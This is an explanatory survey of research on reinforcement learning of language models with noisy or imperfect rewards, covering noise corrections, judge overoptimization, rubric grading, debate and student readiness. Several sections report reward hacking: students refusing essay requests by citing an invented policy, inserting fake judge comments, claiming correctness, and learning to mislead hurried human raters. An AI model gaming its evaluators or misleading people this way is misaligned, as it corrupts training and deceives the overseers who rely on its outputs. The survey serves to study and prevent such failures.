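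Flipping all the rewards in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability $p$, the expected advantage is $(1-2p)$ times the correct one. With 10% noise, the best score was 0.891 when whole groups were flipped and 0.864 when single attempts were, compared with 0.900 for clean rewards. With 30% of groups flipped, the score late in training was only about two points below the clean result. The uncertainty was larger than some of these differences.

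Correlated errors did less harm here, probably because GRPO only compares attempts at the same question. If a checker wrongly accepts every attempt, the error has no effect on training, but if it wrongly accepts only one, that attempt gets a large advantage. Errors are dangerous when they follow the same rule on many different questions.

For the same reason, a panel of judges is less useful than its size suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models made such similar mistakes that the nine together were about as useful as two independent judges.

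### Errors with a pattern

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models to add and subtract decimals, using checkers they had built with known flaws. Random noise delayed learning but hardly affected the final result. Patterned false negatives, even extreme ones, had the same effect. For example, one checker rejected every answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved as usual.

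False positives that followed a pattern were much worse. When a checker accepted answers that were close to the correct one, the students learned to give approximately correct answers. Within about 50 steps, almost every answer earned the reward, and learning stalled.

Egashira and colleagues then made that checker stricter by keeping only the half of the accepted range on one side of the correct answer. For instance, it would accept answers that were slightly too high but reject any that were too low. This checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models trained with it were worse. Its errors pushed every answer in the same direction, whereas errors on both sides give a model no consistent reason to guess high or low.

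Some checkers accepted any answer that contained a certain phrase. The outcome depended on how common the phrase was at first and on its conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that a perfect checker would give to answers containing it:

$$C(t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,A^*(y) \;\big|\; y \text{ contains } t\,\big]$$

Here $t$ is the phrase and $A^*$ is the advantage under correct rewards. Training leveled off too early when a common phrase with a positive value was rewarded, and collapsed when the value was negative. Rare phrases with a negative value mostly disappeared, because correct answers rarely contained them. Calculating $C(t)$ requires gold labels and a phrase one already suspects.

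These flaws were artificial. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied more natural flaws, using wrong reference answers taken from a model's own mistakes. Earlier work had reported that training on such answers did little harm, but Zhu and Kang checked the data and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. After they removed those, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained only on wrong answers scored 8 to 10 points lower than when trained on correct ones, and no better than when rewarded just for putting its answer in a box.

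Wrong majority votes are also a model's own mistakes, but their errors cancelled out, while those in Zhu and Kang's labels didn't. Zhu and Kang used only wrong labels, so there was no correct signal to outweigh the errors. Their labels also stayed the same for three passes through the data, whereas a majority vote changes with the student. In Wilson and colleagues' experiments, labels from the untrained model were almost as accurate as fresh votes (correct on 33% of questions, against 35%), but they delivered only 63% of the gold update, compared with 98% for fresh votes.

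With fixed wrong labels, the average loss was 1.5 points at a 10% error rate and grew steadily as the rate rose, so the rate still matters when the kind of error stays the same. Human mistakes also reduced accuracy. Zhu and Kang corrected a set of 600 examples of turning questions into database queries, 62% of which contained errors. Models trained on the original versions were 5 to 12 points less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

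*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* adds that a label affects training only if the student can produce an answer that matches it. If the student never gives the wrong reference answer, every attempt gets 0 and the question teaches it nothing. Yet when Zhu and Kang used random numbers as labels, which should be fairly harmless by that logic, the model ended up worse than before training. Perhaps the few accidental matches, which GRPO weights heavily, taught it to guess whole numbers, since random labels can still reward the same behaviour on every question.

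### Correcting for known noise

If a developer knows how often a checker errs, the obvious remedy is to undo the errors on average. El Mansouri and colleagues replace each observed reward $\tilde r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}$$

where $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are the false-positive and false-negative rates. The average of $\hat r$ equals the true reward. In plain GRPO this achieves nothing, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any rescaling. They therefore either leave out that division or replace the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without noise.

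In the version without the division, subtracting the group average removes $\rho^+$ from the numerator and leaves the noisy advantage divided by $J$. If all questions share one pair of rates, the correction only increases the reward's weight relative to the KL penalty. It can reverse shrinkage but not misdirection, and a developer could get much the same effect by weakening the penalty. In the GSM8K runs, the correction raised accuracy from 69.4% to 71.2% at $J = 0.7$ and from 48.4% to 56.3% at $J = 0.1$. With real reward models as checkers, the gains on mathematics were 2 to 7 points.

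To estimate the two rates, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training set, about 1,500 questions with gold labels. *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and Liu, 2025) proposes a similar "backward" correction that needs both rates, and a "forward" one that needs only the false-negative rate. According to Gupta and Joshi, developers can estimate that rate during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small second checker. But when Zhu and Kang applied the forward correction to their wrong labels, it failed even with the true error rates. The correction assumes that errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, but the errors in their labels depended on the question.

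Preference pairs have their own version. *Provably Robust DPO (2024)* assumes that someone has swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a known fraction $\varepsilon$ of pairs, at random. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI (2026)* gives the corrected loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

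At $\varepsilon = 0$ this is ordinary DPO, and at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ it is undefined because the labels contain no information. One might expect a correction for noise to trust each label less, but this one does the opposite. If $z$ is the student's current margin in favour of the labelled answer (the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss), the formula simplifies to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,z$$

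The extra term adds a constant push towards the answer labelled as better. Suppose that 20 of 100 similar pairs have swapped labels and the student has not yet learned to favour either answer in any pair. Ordinary DPO pushes each pair with a strength of 0.5. The 20 wrong pushes cancel 20 of the right ones, so the average push is 0.3 in the right direction. Robust DPO pushes each pair with a strength of 0.83, so the average after the same cancellation is 0.5, as it would be with clean labels.

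This works only if the wrong pushes cancel. The extra push also never stops, so a large model that can memorise individual pairs might keep learning the swapped ones.

The correction doesn't restore the lost information either. For a simplified class of models, *Provably Robust DPO* bounds the student's error by a quantity proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

with $d$ parameters and $n$ pairs. If real errors behave like this bound, 20% swapped labels require about 2.8 times as many pairs for the same result, and 40% require 25 times as many. A judge that ranks wrong answers correctly 62% of the time, like GPT-4o with the order-flip check, would need about 17 times as many, even if its mistakes were purely random.

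Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, consider label swaps chosen by an attacker rather than made at random. Their method removes or down-weights the $K$ pairs that most influence the update. It has guarantees against any choice of up to $K$ swaps, but it also removes correctly labeled pairs, which introduces another error.

| Method | What it assumes about the errors | What the developer must know |
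|---|---|---|
| El Mansouri and colleagues | They depend only on whether the answer is correct | Both error rates |
| Cai and colleagues, forward correction | The same | The false-negative rate |
| *Provably Robust DPO* | Each label is swapped at random | The swap rate |
| Yang and colleagues | At most $K$ labels are swapped, in any pattern | An upper limit on $K$ |

Only the last method allows for errors that follow a rule, and it is suited to a small number of them. A judge that prefers long answers could mislabel a third of the pairs, which is far too many to remove. The error rate measured on gold labels doesn't reveal this bias, so a developer who has paid for a few hundred gold labels should also check what the mislabelled pairs have in common, starting with whether the judge chose the longer answer in most of them.

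## How training learns to exploit an imperfect judge

When researchers flip rewards on purpose, they usually choose the error rate. A real judge's error rate changes during training because it depends on the student's answers, which change as the student learns. If the student writes something the judge overrates, training makes it write more of the same. The judge's scores then rise faster than the quality of the answers, and may keep rising after quality starts to fall. Training past the point where quality starts to fall is called overoptimization. It can happen whether the judge is a reward model, a prompted language model, a rubric or a hurried human rater.

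### How a rare flaw becomes a habit

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score for an answer $y$ to a question $x$ as a sum of three parts:

$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $B$ is the judge's bias towards features such as length or flattery, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. The noise mostly averages out. A student can raise its score by increasing either $r_{\text{true}}$ or $B$, and writing a longer answer is usually easier than solving a harder problem.

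Suppose a judge accepts every answer that contains a certain phrase and half of all other answers, and the student uses the phrase 1% of the time. On a test set of the student's answers, this flaw lowers the judge's accuracy by at most one percentage point. In training, answers with the phrase score 0.5 higher on average. Under the sharpening formula with $\beta = 1$, each step multiplies the phrase's odds by $e^{0.5}$, about 1.65. The share of answers with the phrase reaches 60% after ten steps and more than 99% after 20. By then the judge accepts almost every answer, so it is right only as often as the student is.

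Some real judges have blind spots about this simple. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o accepted a lone punctuation mark as a correct answer up to 35% of the time. Two large open models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, accepted the words "Thought process:" 60% to 90% of the time. These judges date from 2024, and newer ones may be harder to fool this way.

Fluent mistakes are harder to guard against. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) describes a small student model trained on school arithmetic with scores from a Qwen2.5-7B judge. The student correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The judge gave the solution 0.82 out of 1, and training reinforced it much as it would a correct one.

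### The rise and fall of the true score

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the gap between score and quality grows. Human labels were too expensive for this, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and optimised a student against each one. Throughout, they tracked the large model's score, which they called the gold score.

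The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues measured how far the student had moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-$n$ sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ answers and doesn't change the student's parameters. Two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

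$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Roughly, $\alpha$ is the early gain per unit of distance, and $\beta$ is how quickly the judge's flaws eat into it. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.)

For best-of-$n$ with the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold score peaks at 1 when $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2$, which corresponds to about 150 samples. With 60,000 samples, as in the researchers' largest test, $d$ is about 3.2 and the gold score falls to 0.66. The extra sampling makes the answers worse, even though the judge rates them more highly.

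Under reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, so a small improvement in the judge can move the peak much farther out. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and about the same $\alpha$. If a larger judge cuts $\beta$ by a third, so that $\alpha/\beta$ rises from 2 to 3, the peak moves from a distance of 2.7 to 7.4.

The paper also shows what the judge picked for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

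| Samples | Highest-scoring answer | Judge's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The judge chose the right answer with ten samples, but with 100 it chose the wrong answer, "a tornado". Scores on a single question vary more than the averages do. The gold model also rates the pothole above the sponge, so it makes mistakes too.

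DPO is also prone to overoptimization, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. Correcting for answer length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

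### Judges that pass the same test

Wang measured the effect by training two students, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against eight language-model judges in 12 combinations. The judges received each solution but no reference answer. The table gives results for some of the combinations after 150 steps, on problems outside the training set.

| Judge | Student | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
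|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

Averaged across random seeds, no combination ever gained more than four points of accuracy. Training the larger student on gold labels raised its accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges were probably the reason it didn't improve when trained with them. The smaller student didn't clearly improve with gold labels either.

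Judges that were better at scoring correct answers above wrong ones before training tended to accept a smaller share of wrong answers later (a correlation of −0.69 across the 12 combinations), but there were large exceptions. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-0.6B were about equally good at judging the 1.5B student's first answers, and each accepted about 54% of the wrong ones. Later in training, Llama accepted 91% of wrong answers and Qwen 99%, and Qwen deteriorated in about half as many steps.

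In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. Some judges reasoned before scoring and others scored immediately. On a fixed test set, an 8B judge that reasoned had an agreement of 89.3 with the gold standard (100 would be perfect). A 14B judge that didn't reason, but had a rubric for each question, reached 89.7.

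As training went on, students trained with the 14B judge got higher scores from it but lower gold scores, while students trained with the 8B judge improved on both. The test set contained answers from ordinary models, so it probably couldn't measure how either judge would handle the odd answers that training produces. Wilson and colleagues' gradient measurements are only mildly reassuring for the same reason. Their reward model pushed in nearly the right direction, but they tested it on answers from untrained models.

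The students with high gold scores hadn't become good writers. After 1,100 training steps with a 4B reasoning judge, a Llama-3.1-8B student refused a request for an essay, citing an invented policy against essays. It then wrote an end-of-response marker, followed by a note praising the refusal. Liu and colleagues read about 100 of the student's answers, and all of them were much the same.

This strategy worked against the gold standard as well as the judge, even after the researchers rewrote the gold standard's instructions to warn against it. It also worked against GPT-4.1, the judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard, where the student scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A stronger judge is therefore a poor safeguard if it shares the training judge's weaknesses, though a person who read a few of the answers would have seen the problem at once.

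### Rubrics reward what they list

A rubric replaces one vague verdict with several specific ones, which should leave less room for bias. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question. In one version of their method, a judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion ($c_j = 1$ or $0$), and the reward is the weighted share it meets:

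$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

In the version that worked best, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall grade. GPT-4o-mini was the judge and Qwen2.5-7B the student. The scores below are from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians.

| What the judge had | Student's score |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the question and answer | 23.9% |
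| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Rubrics and reference answers both clearly raised scores, but GPT-4o-mini also graded the final test, so a student that had learned to exploit it would have scored well too. The method also gave a relative improvement of up to 7% over plain grading on GPQA's science questions, which have definite answers, so at least some of the gain was real.

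Adding up scores for separate criteria can hide a serious mistake. One of the paper's examples asks how much bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood, and the rubric calls for about 150 units in the first four hours. Under the researchers' weights, the seven criteria total 5.3 points, and the correct dose is worth 1. An answer that recommends 600 units but meets the other six criteria would still score 81%.

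Later experiments trained students on rubrics for longer and graded them by a better standard. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o-mini as judge with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini for training and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, grade the students every 20 steps.

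| Experiment | Judge | Student | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-8B | Peaked at 31.2% near step 240, then declined |
| Yang and colleagues, science | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-8B | Peaked at 67.5% near step 200, then fell to about 46% by step 600 |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | Peaked at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450 |
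| Mahmoud and colleagues, medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen2.5-7B | Still rising at the end |

In Yang and colleagues' medical run, GPT-4o-mini's own score had meanwhile climbed to 72%.

Mahmoud and colleagues also had three frontier models check a student's answers on the criteria that, according to the judge, it had just started to satisfy. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the share of these new credits that all three models rejected grew from 39% to 65% over the medical run. With GPT-OSS-120B as judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges mistakenly gave credit for half of a two-part requirement, for claims the answer only implied, and for text on roughly the right topic.

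A better judge can't make up for what the rubric leaves out. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the frontier models preferred the trained student's answers on 85.8% of questions when they graded by the rubric. When they compared the answers without it, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The trained student's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for getting facts right or leaving things out. A student can therefore raise its score by adding claims, even if some are false.

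*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar split in medical consultations. Training raised the answers' coverage of required content by five points but lowered their appropriateness by 28 points, to less than half its starting level. Judges from two other model families preferred the untrained model. A judge from the same family as the training judge also preferred it but rated the damage as smaller, so a developer who tests with such a judge will probably underestimate the harm.

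*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that student models can also earn credit simply by claiming to be correct. After 600 training steps, all eight of one student's answers to a question received full marks in 41.2% of groups, so the rubric could not distinguish between them. Scores fell when the researchers regraded such answers with a judge that had to quote supporting text.

### People in a hurry

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training can also make wrong answers more convincing to people. One model answered questions about long passages and trained against a reward model based on human judgments. Another wrote programs and earned a reward for passing the two easiest tests. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program.

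| Task and reward | Rise in human approval, in points | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers were hardly more correct than before. The trained students invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, and faulty ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Students trained on gold labels misled people far less often, which suggests the flawed rewards were the cause.

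However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the code and found what they describe as major bugs that made the setup unrealistic and easy to exploit. They corrected one of the three experiments and couldn't reproduce its result. In a forum post of the same title, they say they don't dispute the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The incentive seems real, but these figures are weak evidence of how much models learn to mislead people in ordinary training. There is much better evidence that students learn to fool model judges.

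### Stopping earlier

A KL penalty is the standard way to keep the student from drifting too far from its starting point, but it doesn't improve the judge. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the student had moved, with or without a penalty. The penalty made training converge sooner, much like stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings, but Liu and colleagues also found that a KL penalty didn't stop the gold score from falling.

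Stopping early works if the developer knows when to stop, and the judge's own score gives no hint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no better judge. They put the rubric in the student's prompt, have it write answers, and then measure how probable those answers are with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, \text{rubric})\big]$$

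Each logarithm is an average per token. $\Delta$ is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the student learns to write the same text without the rubric as it would with it. In all four main runs, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the frontier models' score. This is promising, but each run used a single random seed. $\Delta$ also can't detect a poor rubric, only exploitation of the judge, because a student can follow a poor rubric perfectly.

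### Several judges, or a changing one

If several judges have different flaws, an answer that fools one may not fool the rest. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a study that concludes in its title that ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Ensembles also take more compute to run, and adding judges that make the same mistakes helps little.

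Yang and colleagues' rubric dropout gets some of the same benefit from one judge. At each step it ignores a random part of the rubric, using the same part for all answers to a question so that their rewards remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion is then rewarded only when that criterion is kept. Removing about half the criteria raised the 8B student's average gold score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Peak scores stayed about the same. Dropout slowed the later decline but didn't stop it, as the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that methods that act during training also leave the rubric's own defects in place, and proposes repairing them beforehand.

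A developer could also retrain the judge on the student's latest answers, so that it learns to reject new tricks. Gao and colleagues calculated what this might achieve. If $k$ successive judges each cover an equal part of the total distance $d$, the final gold score rises by

$$\beta\, d \log k$$

With $\beta = 0.25$, $d = 4$ and four judges, the gain is about 1.4. They didn't train a model this way, and the formula assumes that each new judge is as reliable on the new answers as the first was on the old ones. Someone would also have to label those new answers correctly.

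Some developers now use judges that change along with the student. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 judges its own answers during training, using rubrics, and Kimi K2 also critiques its own answers. Such a judge keeps up with the student's abilities, but it probably has the same misconceptions as the student. GPT-4o, for instance, was worse at ranking its own wrong answers than at ranking other models' wrong answers.

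### More thought and outside information

Letting a judge reason for longer delays exploitation. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, models trained with a judge that reasoned for about 43 tokens overoptimized more severely than those trained with one that used about 200. Models trained with judges that reasoned for nearly 1,000 tokens got the highest gold scores, but they also learned to fake refusals. The judge also had to learn from the gold standard's written reasoning. Without it, even judges with similar agreement scores failed in training. More reasoning may just push models towards tricks that also work on stronger judges.

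Reference answers give the judge outside information. In experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, giving the judge a reference answer raised the student's score by nearly eight points. Tools such as calculators can also provide outside information where they apply. But reference answers are gold labels, and the hardest tasks don't have any.

### A critic that argues against the student

In debate, a second model points out flaws in an answer before the judge rules on it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The trained model played both roles, writing a solution and then, with a different prompt, a critique of it. The judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward, $r$,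 was the share of votes that the answer was correct, and the critic's was $1 - r$.

Without a critic, the student quickly learned to exploit the judge by declaring problems flawed and inserting comments made to look like the judge's. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained these fake comments. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and accuracy fell.

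With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with gold labels, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. More importantly, accuracy then stayed near its peak, which matters when a developer has no gold labels for deciding when to stop training. Some of this stability may have come from slower training, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on solutions, but that wouldn't obviously explain the higher peak.

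The critic can also exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, until Kenton and colleagues capped the length of its critiques, testing limits of up to 150 words. When they weakened the judge by not letting it reason at length, the critic invented quotations and errors. Letting the solver reply restored most of the lost accuracy, though its replies relied on capital letters and accusations against the critic. Kenton and colleagues also cite a parallel study in which debate made solutions more accurate but the critic still misled the judge with spurious objections.

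Other changes to the format were less successful. Showing the judge two solutions to compare led to faster exploitation than showing it one. Asking for numbered steps also led to faster exploitation, and accuracy peaked at a lower level. A critic that didn't train alongside the solver brought no benefit.

Debate also can't expose a mistake that none of the models involved recognises. The solver and critic were the same model, and the judge was a closely related one. Even a critic that can identify the correct verdict may struggle to convince the judge of it. Kenton and colleagues found that the critic learned to classify solutions accurately when trained on gold labels, but improved only slowly when rewarded instead for persuading the judge of the correct verdict.

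## Which models can learn from weak signals

The results of training depend on the student as well as the judge, and the same signal can improve one model and harm another. Training with majority voting tripled Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the AIME but lowered Mistral-Nemo's from near zero to zero. To find out why, Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles under three kinds of weak supervision: very few questions, partly wrong labels, and rewards generated by the student itself.

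The Qwen2.5 models were pretrained on 18 trillion tokens, and the Qwen2.5-Math versions on another trillion tokens of mathematics. The Llama models were pretrained on 9 trillion tokens and then tuned to follow general instructions. Graph puzzles are rare in both families' pretraining data.

### Eight questions, thousands of answers

In the first experiment every label was correct, but there were only eight questions. The student wrote 64 answers to each question at every step. Rahman and colleagues define the training reward as levelling off at the first step where it reaches 99% of its highest value. The table gives the gains up to that step, in percentage points.

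| Training questions | Student | Reward levels off at step | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 10.5 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 or 42.6 | 7.0 |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | 3.9 |
| Science | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 268 | 25.3 | 14.5 |
| Science | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 161 | 32.3 | 6.4 |
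| Science | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61 | 7.3 | 1.8 |

(The paper gives two different figures for Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH-500.)

After the reward levelled off, further training usually added little, because GRPO provides no learning signal once a model answers all eight training questions correctly every time. Llama reached that point in 55 steps, so it had far less time to learn anything general. It needed at least 512 questions for meaningful gains on new problems, whereas the Qwen models did about as well on mathematics with eight questions as with 2,048.

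Rahman and colleagues conclude that the length of this first phase predicts how well a model generalises. This holds when comparing the two model families, but less well within the Qwen family. Qwen2.5-1.5B levelled off much sooner than the mathematical version and still gained more on MATH-500, although it gained less on the science questions.

The students also may not have learned much mathematics. Eight science questions raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 almost as much as eight mathematics questions did. Training the 7B version on eight graph puzzles raised its score by 21.0 points. A model can't learn algebra from eight graph puzzles, so the training must have brought out an ability the model already had or taught it to format its answers properly. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) examines the second possibility, looking at how much of the gain on unfamiliar subjects comes from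 answer format.

The share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts supports the same conclusion. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, it rose by only 2.6 points, so most of the 29.7-point gain came from solving the same problems more reliably. On AIME 2024, however, the share rose by 16.7 points, or five of the 30 problems.

### Wrong labels and self-generated rewards

For the second experiment, Rahman and colleagues corrupted a fraction of the labels in a set of 2,048 questions. For each chosen question, they sampled 96 answers from the student before training and used its most common wrong answer as the label, rather than a random one. This is a demanding test because the student often gives the answer that is rewarded under the bad label.

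With up to 30% of labels corrupted, most student models did about as well as with clean labels. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% corrupted. With 50% or more corrupted, Llama got worse in mathematics and science, and Qwen got worse on graph puzzles. Llama's training reward in mathematics was almost the same at every level of corruption, so it learned the wrong answers about as easily as the right ones.

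The 70% figure is hard to reconcile with Zhu and Kang's results. They also used a model's own mistakes as labels, and found losses that grew steadily from a 10% error rate. Some of the "wrong" labels behind the 70% figure may have been right, a mistake Zhu and Kang found in earlier studies, which would put the real error rate below 70%. Rahman and colleagues relied on a rule-based checker, so a student's most common "wrong" answer could easily be a correct one in an unusual form.

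In the third experiment, the models trained on 1,024 questions with no gold labels. Majority voting gave lasting gains only to the maths-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, in mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-3B improved in science at first but collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose but gave 0 as its final answer, and it also gave 0 when asked for the top speed of a wheel. Rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every setting, even for the specialised model.

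A reward that levels off early is therefore a useful warning, and monitoring it takes no extra work. Students whose reward levelled off quickly with clean labels generally also coped badly with wrong labels and with voting. But an early plateau doesn't always mean that training is doing harm. In experiments by He and colleagues, a student training on 32 questions soon gave the same answer every time it attempted a given question, yet it never collapsed.

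### Reasoning that supports the answer

Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o group a student's solutions by approach. Llama's solutions were more varied than Qwen's, so the failing models were not stuck in one way of solving problems.

According to the paper, Llama lacked reasoning that led to its answers in mathematics. The paper calls a solution faithful if its steps justify the final answer, whether or not that answer is correct. A larger share of Llama's correct answers came with reasoning that didn't support them, which suggests that it had memorised the answers to the training questions instead of learning a method it could apply to new problems.

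This account is plausible, but the measurements behind it are fairly weak. OpenAI's o3, another language model, judged whether the reasoning supported the answer, on eight questions at a time. To check o3, Rahman and colleagues compared its judgments with those of two other models and found substantial agreement (a kappa of 0.75 and 0.65, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The comparison covered only 16 solutions, all from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and none of the Llama solutions on which the main finding depends. They also report "fair alignment" in a small check by people.

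Faithfulness, or whether the reasoning supports the answer, separated the models only in mathematics. In science nearly all the reasoning was faithful, and on graph puzzles Qwen and Llama were about equally faithful. To fit the results in all three subjects, the researchers had to measure how varied the faithful solutions were.

Their measure of variety is itself a little odd. If a student's solutions fall into $K$ groups with shares $p_i$, its score is

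$$\mathrm{Div} = \frac{e^{H} - 1}{K - 1}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i$$

The formula measures how evenly a student uses its approaches more than how many it has. A student that divides 16 solutions evenly between two approaches gets the maximum score of 1, while one that uses four approaches, one of them 13 times and the others once each, gets 0.33. Llama's higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it could solve a problem in more ways.

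### Preparing Llama beforehand

The stronger evidence comes from an experiment that tried to give Llama what it lacked. Rahman and colleagues took Llama-3.2-3B before any instruction tuning, pretrained one copy on a further 52 billion tokens of mathematics, and left another unchanged. They then made two versions of each copy by fine-tuning on the same 43,500 mathematics questions, one with full reasoning and one with final solutions only. They ran reinforcement learning on all four versions in three settings, using eight questions, 70% wrong labels, or majority voting.

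| Preparation | Eight questions | 70% wrong labels | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Full reasoning | Modest gain | No gain | Modest gain |
| More pretraining, solutions only | Little or no gain | Modest gain | Little or no gain |
| More pretraining, full reasoning | Largest gain | Largest gain | Largest gain |

Fine-tuning on full reasoning also made Llama's own reasoning more faithful and delayed the point at which its reward levelled off. Extra pretraining amplified the effect but couldn't replace the fine-tuning. Llama's architecture was therefore probably not the problem, and when a weak signal fails, a developer can try preparing the student model better instead of training it for longer.

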